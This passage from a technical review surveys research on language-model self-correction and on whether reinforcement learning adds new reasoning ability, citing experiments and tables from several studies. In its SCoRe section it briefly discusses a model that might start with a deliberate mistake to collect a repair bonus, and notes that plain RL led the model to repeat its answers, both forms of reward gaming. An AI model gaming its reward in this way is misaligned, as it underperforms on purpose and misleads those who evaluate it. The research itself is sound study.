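The Self-Refine loop failed with a weaker model, the small open-weight chat model Vicuna-13B. It could write first drafts but often couldn't produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, it tended to repeat its draft instead of revising it, or make up a conversation. They suspect that its training on conversations had not prepared it to follow examples of a new task. So although Self-Refine needs no additional training, it depends on earlier training that taught the model to follow such prompts.

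### Revision with and without the answer key

Other researchers had also reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of these methods, including the well-known Reflexion, relied on the correct answers. After each attempt, the software compared the model's answer with the correct one and stopped if they matched. The model therefore retried only its wrong answers, so self-correction could never make a right answer wrong.

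They ran the same kind of loop with and without this check. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | First answer | Stopping on the correct answer | One round, no check | Two rounds, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
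| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Using the correct answers to decide when to revise can raise accuracy even if the revisions are random guesses. CommonsenseQA questions have five options. Suppose that, whenever GPT-3.5 was wrong, a program picked one of the other four options at random, and then one of the remaining three if that was wrong too. These two guesses would fix half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where an answer can be any number, but the answer key still determined which revisions were kept.

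GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell sharply when it revised its answers without the answer key, partly because of the prompt. An instruction to find problems with an answer implies that there are some, and the wrong options in this test are usually plausible. One round of revision lowered Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy to 43.5% with one feedback prompt but only to 58.0% with another, which was an instruction to verify the answer. The second prompt lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by only half a point, or one of the 200 questions tested. But no wording that Huang and colleagues tried raised either model's score.

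They also re-examined a task on which Self-Refine had succeeded, writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt for the first draft had not clearly said that all the concepts must appear, so the feedback step, which checked for missing ones, was supplying part of the task description. When the first prompt asked for all the concepts, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of them in its first draft, compared with the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reached with the original prompt. Applying Self-Refine to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Researchers have since adjusted their tests to avoid this problem. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), for example, runs Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts.

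To be worthwhile, revision also needs to outperform simpler uses of the same computation. One round of revision takes three calls to the model. On GSM8K, a majority vote over three answers raised the accuracy of a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of that model read and revised one another's answers. The debate reached 83.0% after two rounds and nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

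### When a second look pays

Revision improves accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and gets 80 right. It then checks its own work and flags 12 of the 20 wrong attempts and 10 of the 80 right ones as mistaken. When it rewrites the flagged attempts, six of the 12 wrong ones become right and eight of the 10 right ones become wrong. The model now has 78 right answers, two fewer than before, even though most of the attempts it flagged were wrong.

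In general, if p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

accuracy after revision = p + (1 − p)·r − p·s

Revision raises accuracy when r/s is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. If r is 30%, s is 10% and 80 of 100 attempts are right, then r/s is 3 and p/(1 − p) is 4, so revision does harm. On a harder problem with only 50 right attempts out of 100, the same critic would repair 15 and spoil 5, raising the total to 60. A critic with these rates helps when first-answer accuracy is below 75% and does harm when it is above.

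Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a safer use of the critic, which is to choose among attempts and rewrite none of them. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the attempts the model approves − accuracy of all its attempts

In the example, the critic approves 70 right attempts and 8 wrong ones. An attempt picked from these is right 90% of the time, so the gap is almost 10 points, even though rewriting with the same critic lowered accuracy by 2 points. When the model only chooses, a mistaken objection does little harm, because other right attempts remain. Filtering helps if the model approves right answers more readily than wrong ones, though people often explain the gap less exactly, by saying that a model must be better at judging answers than at producing them. For rewriting to help, the model must also be able to produce a right answer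 after objecting, and must seldom object to a right one.

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from base models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap grew steadily with pre-training computation when the researchers expressed it as a share of the possible improvement and had the models write out their reasoning before giving a score. When the researchers varied the judge and the generator separately, a stronger judge increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it because the stronger generator's errors were harder to spot.

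The gap also varied by task. On trivia questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Someone who doesn't know the answer to such a question can't easily check one either. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles only the largest models gained, even though checking a filled grid is far easier than filling one. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and choosing among its attempts raised this to 25.8%. Models with up to 7 billion parameters gained practically nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that pre-training had taught most of the models how to check mathematics but not sudoku. If so, whether a model has learned to check answers to a task matters more than how easy they are to check in principle.

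Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that score answers, found that a language model's skill at judging is closely related to its skill at reasoning, especially in mathematics and code. Training that makes a model a better reasoner may therefore also make it a better critic. But a better reasoner makes fewer errors, and those that remain are harder to find.

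### Why imitating corrections was not enough

In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own successful reasoning. The obvious way to teach revision is to train a model on its own successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and competition problems from MATH. The model answered each problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. It received the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong.

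For one version, they collected the model's own revisions and fine-tuned it on those that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. For another, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also expanded both training sets with examples in which a right answer stays right. The table compares these versions with SCoRe, the method they developed afterwards, and gives repaired and spoiled answers as percentages of all problems.

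| Method | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Self-Refine, no additional training | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
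| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training on successful corrections alone made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, because every example showed a first answer that needed changing. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged fixed this but made the models reluctant to change anything, and the one trained on pairs never corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

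Kumar and colleagues found another problem with imitation. As the model trained on the pairs, it became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Training had changed the mistakes it made, so the examples no longer matched them.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model always trains on its current mistakes. But rewarding only a correct second answer also failed to teach self-correction. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems either by learning to revise or by giving its best answer first and repeating it, and this model learned to repeat its answer.

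### How SCoRe teaches revision

SCoRe prevents this with two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the reward depends only on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. The first answers therefore still contain the usual mistakes, and the model can increase its reward only by correcting them in the second answer.

In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second answer also receives a bonus:

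bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 1 + 2 = 3 for the second attempt, and repeating a right answer earns 1. Spoiling a right answer costs 2. Adding up both attempts, a mistake followed by a repair earns more than two right answers, so one might worry that the model would learn to start with a deliberate mistake. It doesn't seem to have done so, because first answers were right 60.0% of the time with the bonus and without it.

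On MATH, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of this improvement came from the model learning when to leave an answer alone. It changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only slightly, from 4.6% to 5.8%.

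The gain is also large partly because the baseline was poor. The instruction suggested that the solution might contain an error, and the untrained model accepted this too readily. With Self-Refine's prompts, the same model lost only 1.0 point. Compared with that result, SCoRe's advantage in self-correction is 5.4 points.

The results on programming are better evidence that training can improve the repairs themselves. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. The gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, and the share of programs repaired rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

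Training also changed the best way to use computation when answering. When the model could generate 32 solutions per maths problem, a majority vote over 32 separate attempts improved accuracy by 7.4 points. Making 16 attempts, revising each one once and then voting improved it by 10.5 points. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with models that had not been trained to revise, voting alone had worked better. However, SCoRe needs known correct answers during training, and Kumar and colleagues used it to train for only one round of revision.

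### Training on mistakes from the start

SCoRe teaches revision at the end of training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether it is better to include corrected mistakes in pre-training. People usually delete errors they notice while writing, so ordinary text contains few examples of a mistake followed immediately by its correction.

The researchers used artificial word problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each of several schools. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find an order in which the quantities can be calculated. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. To create training data, the researchers inserted such false starts into correct solutions, each followed by a special marker for going back and then by the correct step.

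One model was pre-trained on error-free solutions and another on solutions with a very high rate of corrected mistakes. On the hardest problems of one set, which needed 23 operations when training problems had needed at most 15, the first model got 78% right and the second got 94%. Both were trained on the same number of tokens, so the second saw fewer problems. Pre-training on corrected mistakes did not make models prone to making them. At a more moderate rate of inserted mistakes, models went back to correct a step less than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

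Ye and colleagues found that detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. They could tell with 99% accuracy, from the internal values of a model trained only on error-free solutions, whether a given quantity was ready to calculate. When the model made a mistake, these values indicated the problem about 60% of the time, as soon as the model had written the name of the wrong quantity. But having the software go back and sample the step again after each such signal raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to about 80%, because the model often lacked a better step to take.

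Light fine-tuning failed to teach a model to correct its mistakes. Ye and colleagues took a model pre-trained on error-free solutions and trained a small number of extra weights on solutions containing corrected mistakes, using a common method called LoRA that takes little computation. This did not significantly improve accuracy, despite a long training run and many different settings. Updating all the weights did work, but needed about as much computation as pre-training. They concluded that corrected mistakes belong in the pre-training data.

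That conclusion seems at odds with Gandhi and colleagues' result, in which brief fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning was enough to get Llama to backtrack. The results may differ because Llama was pre-trained on a wide range of text, which probably included at least some checking and backtracking, whereas Ye and colleagues' model was pre-trained on data without mistakes. Brief training could then make a rare behavior more common in Llama without being enough to teach it to Ye and colleagues' model. The artificial problems also have only one kind of mistake, so they don't show how much training on corrected mistakes would help a general-purpose model. In the same experiments, inserting a randomly chosen later step as a false start worked nearly as well as designing real errors. This requires no understanding of the solution, so it could make such data easier to produce.

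### Correction in base models

If ordinary pre-training data contains some examples of correction, a base model might learn a little of it without special training. The company Essential AI looked for this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). It tested OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, using 40 of the checkpoints (intermediate versions) that OLMo-2's developers had published. These came from different points in the pre-training of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

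They took correct solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, and had another language model plant small errors that led to a wrong answer. For general knowledge, they used misleading context. They gave each checkpoint the question and the faulty solution, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. Across six sets of problems, checkpoints made at least one correction in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set. One correction is a low bar, since some sets contained thousands of problems. The trend is more informative, because accuracy rose with the logarithm of pre-training computation, with an average correlation of 0.76, and models explicitly pointed out the error more often as computation increased.

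The researchers compared "Wait," with no prompt and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake" to find out what the word contributed. Models recovered from some errors even without a prompt, and much more often with the full sentence. After "Wait," alone, they did about as well as with the full sentence if they went on to mention an error, and about as well as with no prompt if they didn't. The word helped by getting the model to look for an error, and more pre-training made this more likely. That fits the view that test-time methods bring out abilities learned in pre-training.

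Correcting a planted error is easier for a model than correcting its own. When the researchers used each model's own wrong solutions, checkpoints made at least one correction in only 154 of the 240 combinations. Accuracy was also less closely related to pre-training, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.69. Part of the reason is that the questions were unusually hard, since every checkpoint of the same size had failed them. Models learned to state that something was wrong before they learned to correct it, the same order that Ye and colleagues found with artificial problems.

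Base models very rarely reconsider what they have written without being prompted. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found signs of reconsideration in about 0.6% of the answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, gave to MATH-500. When they gave the base model the opening of a solution by a reasoning model trained from it, cut off just before the reasoning model wrote "wait", the base model began to reconsider in 18.6% of cases. The reasoning model did so in nearly all of its answers.

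Zhu and colleagues take this as proof of a latent ability, and they could also strengthen or weaken the habit by steering the model's activations. But they count every attempt to reconsider, whether or not it succeeds. In the example they print, the base model reconsiders a problem about a sequence and settles on 2, but the correct answer is 504. The opening borrowed from the reasoning model may also have prompted the base model to imitate its style. Pre-training gave the base model a habit of reconsidering that appears only rarely, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero probably began its reinforcement learning with a similar habit.

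### Revision by newer models

Researchers still often cite the failures of 2023 as a general fact. *AhaPro* (November 2026), a test of sudden insights in reasoning, describes intrinsic self-correction as unreliable and cites Huang and colleagues, whose experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, which are several generations old.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Each model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer without outside information. The SAT task is to find true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. BBEH contains difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after revision. The last column is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on HLE, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

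| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6, 65.0 | 75.6, 93.6 | 78.6, 92.7 | 60.7, 82.9 | 97.0, 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0, 25.7 | 28.8, 31.9 | 35.3, 47.0 | 38.2, 43.4 | 80.9, 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8, 26.5 | 35.0, 34.5 | 39.0, 42.8 | 42.0, 47.8 | 84.0, 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5, 12.5 | 11.0, 13.5 | 13.5, 20.0 | 16.5, 23.5 | 34.2, 35.4 |

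Revision helped in 18 of the 20 cases, and the two losses were small. The clearest gains were on SAT, where a model can check its answer against each condition in turn. All five models changed few right answers to wrong ones there, at most 2.1% of the total. Within BBEH, revision also helped more on the kinds of problem that two other language models had rated as easier to verify. Models now seem able to use a check when the task provides a clear one, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed to do on grade-school mathematics.

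The gains on HLE are weaker evidence of self-correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first, and revision made more than three quarters of those answers wrong. Revision corrected only about an eighth of the wrong answers, but accuracy rose because there were so many of them. A model that guessed again could show a similar pattern, so an improved answer doesn't prove that the model recognised what was wrong with the first one. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch outside reasoning, where a model made its replies less toxic more often than it could pick the less toxic of two replies.

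The strongest model gained least, apart from its last 3 points on SAT. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had less room to improve, or had already corrected itself while reasoning towards its first answer. If a model has been trained to write a long chain of thought, asking it separately to check its answer may repeat work it has already done. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, both with and without reasoning training, accuracy under self-correction starts to fall once the reasoning exceeds a certain length.

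These newer results don't show that models can revise well without being trained to, because all five models had been through full training and their developers have published little about what that training included. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with a majority vote that used the same number of calls. In 2023, revision had done worse than the vote in that comparison.

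## Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability

R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught it to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. The difference matters for all three views of test-time computation. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, the ability came from pre-training, and a base model with many attempts and a good checker could do as well. But if it teaches the model to solve problems the base model can't, extra attempts are no substitute for the training.

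### Comparing models over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two explanations with pass@k. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Pass@k measures reliability when k is one, and approximates the share of problems a model can solve at all when k is large. If training had taught a model to solve new problems, it should stay ahead of the starting model however many attempts both get.

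The mathematics experiments used base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments on programming and on questions about pictures started from models that already had some fine-tuning. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A stronger trained model, DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

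Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. Each cell of the table gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems | New problems from the same source | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
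| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled everywhere, while pass@256 had barely changed. The base model's lead is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH-500, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. A clear loss appeared only with longer training, when the score on new problems fell by 5 points. The safer conclusion is that nearly all of the gain was in reliability.

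The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

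They then looked at whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the more typical of its own. This check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that reward training changed the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

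Distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, which strengthens the evidence that reinforcement learning did not expand it.

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to where the examples come from. There are too many possible texts to search at random, so a model under reinforcement learning explores only by sampling the kinds of text it learned to produce in pre-training. Attempts that differ greatly from those are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. A teacher's solutions can include kinds of text the model did not learn to produce in pre-training. But Yue and colleagues' training run was also short. It had 450 steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem, which makes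 about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the number R1-Zero made.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picked one at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of picking the right answer at least once, and a language model can guess better than that. Given many attempts, a base model might therefore match the score of a model trained with reinforcement learning without ever solving the problem.

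Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six.

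Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ran the check on a much larger scale. They defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. To judge the reasoning, they had a small reasoning model read each solution several times, and they inspected doubtful cases by hand. They tested DAPO-32B and its base model, the same pair for which Yue and colleagues had found a crossing.

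They found the crossing again when they counted only final answers. On the stricter measure, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was widest on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

If an automatic judge accepts some faulty reasoning, the base model benefits more than the trained model, because it reaches more right answers through faulty reasoning. Judging errors could explain the trained model's lead only if the judge rejected sound reasoning more often when the base model wrote it, perhaps because the base model's solutions are sketchier. Hand counts by Yue and colleagues suggest that base models solve some hard AIME problems properly, but these counts cover only a handful of problems and a smaller model. Lucky guesses therefore probably account for a good part of the base model's recovery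 at high k on AIME.

On other benchmarks, lucky guesses don't fully explain why the base model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts. On MATH-500 and another competition set, the base model solved nearly every problem with correct reasoning when given enough attempts, so training could add little. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even when the reasoning had to be correct as well as the answer. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training, which used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has many physics questions with free-form answers.

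Guessing cannot explain success in programming, where an attempt has to pass tests. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, with the distilled model it started from. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead at up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on LiveCodeBench with other models, so the result seems to depend on how the reinforcement learning was done.

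### Longer and more varied training

Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that models in earlier experiments had no chance to explore because training ended too soon and covered only one subject. Their method, ProRL, trains a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. In long runs, a model's answers become more and more alike, which leaves it nothing new to learn from. ProRL counters this partly by penalizing the model for drifting away from a reference copy. It occasionally replaces the reference with the current model, so the penalty slows the drift without limiting how far it can go.

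According to Wen and colleagues, the developers reported new reasoning patterns after this training, but also some decline in pass@k. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the positive claim more narrowly, as a gain on tasks where the starting model did poorly, particularly puzzles about shapes made of letters.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL's trained model with its starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that could already reason at length. They gave both models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question, depending on the test, and recorded which questions each solved at least once.

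| Questions solved by | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the model after ProRL (second version) | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

A question that a model solves about once in n attempts may or may not appear on such a list by chance. But if chance were the only cause, gains and losses should roughly balance, and the losses were more than three times the gains. Other trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, though by smaller margins.

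The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised success with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the trained model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried.

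So the longer training let the model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, most of them outside mathematics, but left it unable to solve a larger number that it previously could. Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version solved more problems with one attempt at each (40.8% against 36.0%) but fewer with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

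### Why training loses rare solutions

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can't show that a model has learned nothing new, because the total combines gains and losses.

Their argument starts from the fact that training usually samples about eight attempts at each problem. Suppose one of the eight succeeds and the true success rate is 1/8. Then pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1, so more training on that problem can't meaningfully raise it. The training still shifts probability from rarer solutions to the most common ones. Most updates in an ordinary run are of this kind.

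They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable as training continued.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Under DeepSeek's formula, a group in which every attempt fails does not change the model, so they gave each failure a reward of −1. This makes the model's usual wrong answers less probable and all other answers more probable, including a right answer it had never sampled. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder tests.

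A refined version of this method brought modest gains. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 63.3% of AIME 2025, against 53.3% for the base model, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the three other tests, it scored within half a point of the base model. The method's main benefit was to raise pass@1 by about 9 to 13 points on those three tests without the usual losses when many attempts are allowed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes those losses to problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model has found a right one.

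The timing of gains and losses varies between runs. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. By contrast, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score with the most attempts fell sharply over the first 160 steps, then rose slowly together with pass@1. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether size is the reason, but a pattern found in 7-billion-parameter models may not hold for much larger ones.

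### Problems the base model never solves

The clearest evidence against a fixed limit comes from a task on which the starting model never succeeded. Sun and colleagues based it on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. They made up new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so no model could have seen solutions. A typical puzzle asks for a program that accepts every tape containing a certain sequence of colours. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in one family with 128 attempts.

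Training with a reward only for fully correct programs failed because the model wrote none. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no programs fully correct. Sun and colleagues then switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more steps, after which its accuracy climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

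This model was given no worked solutions, but the partial reward gave it more information than an ordinary check of the final answer would, and mathematics problems rarely offer anything similar. The result is also limited evidence of new reasoning ability. In a second set of tasks, on simulating bouncing balls, models trained by Sun and colleagues handled harder cases and some combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem required a qualitatively different kind of solution.

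Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out when a rare action becomes established. They trained very small models from scratch on games in which a familiar tool usually works but sometimes stops working permanently, so the player should switch to another tool after a few failures. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch. They then applied reinforcement learning, grouping several attempts at each problem.

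The model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt in that group switches and wins. The expected number of such groups over a whole run, calculated beforehand from the base model, predicted whether the run would succeed. One run in ten learned to switch when about 10 such groups were expected, compared with half of runs at 35 and nine in ten at 80. When the pre-training games showed the switch in only one of 232 relevant decisions, no run learned it on the original training budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times that budget.

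Runs nearly always learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the right tool on one of the obstacles but still learned to choose it there, because it had learned the general habit on other obstacles. This weakens the inference from pass@k tests that reinforcement learning can't teach a base model to solve a problem it fails in a thousand attempts. Training may still teach the missing step through other problems where that step sometimes succeeds. R1-Zero's training had about 330,000 groups of 16 attempts. A step that works once in 10,000 attempts would have succeeded in roughly 500 of those groups, if every question had allowed the model to use it. The threshold of 35 comes from models with about ten million parameters and changes with the training recipe, so it can't be used to estimate how many groups R1-Zero would have needed.

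A teacher can supply the first successes instead. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't be attributed to reward alone, since part of the training was imitation, but very little imitation was enough.

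### Varying difficulty and prior exposure

It is hard to know what the pre-training data of a commercial or even an open model covered, so any success after reinforcement learning might come from something in that data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the data themselves.

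Their problems are chains of simple arithmetic told as a story. For example, if a park has 2 elephants and a zoo has 4 more animals than that, finding the total takes two operations. A program first generates the network of quantities and then puts it into words, using a setting such as a zoo or a school, so the researchers could vary the number of operations and the setting separately. Because the program records every intermediate quantity, they could check each step, and they counted an attempt as correct only if all of its steps and its answer were right. This excluded lucky guesses, which are the weak point of pass@k in mathematics.

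They pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could solve almost all such problems given 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and hardly any with 15 to 20. They then ran reinforcement learning four times, starting from this base model each time and using 200,000 samples from a different range of difficulty: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20.

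On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved and pass@128 did not, whichever range the model was trained on. On harder problems, pass@128 could also rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised it both for problems of that length and for those with 15 to 20, which were longer than any the model had seen in either stage of training. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on easy problems or on the very hardest worked less well, because the model has little left to learn from easy problems and almost never earns a reward on the hardest ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the range where training works best the model's "edge of competence".

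The researchers next tested how much a model must already have learned about a setting. The pre-training data had problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting. A second setting appeared only in problems with two operations, and they varied how common these were. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with up to 20 operations.

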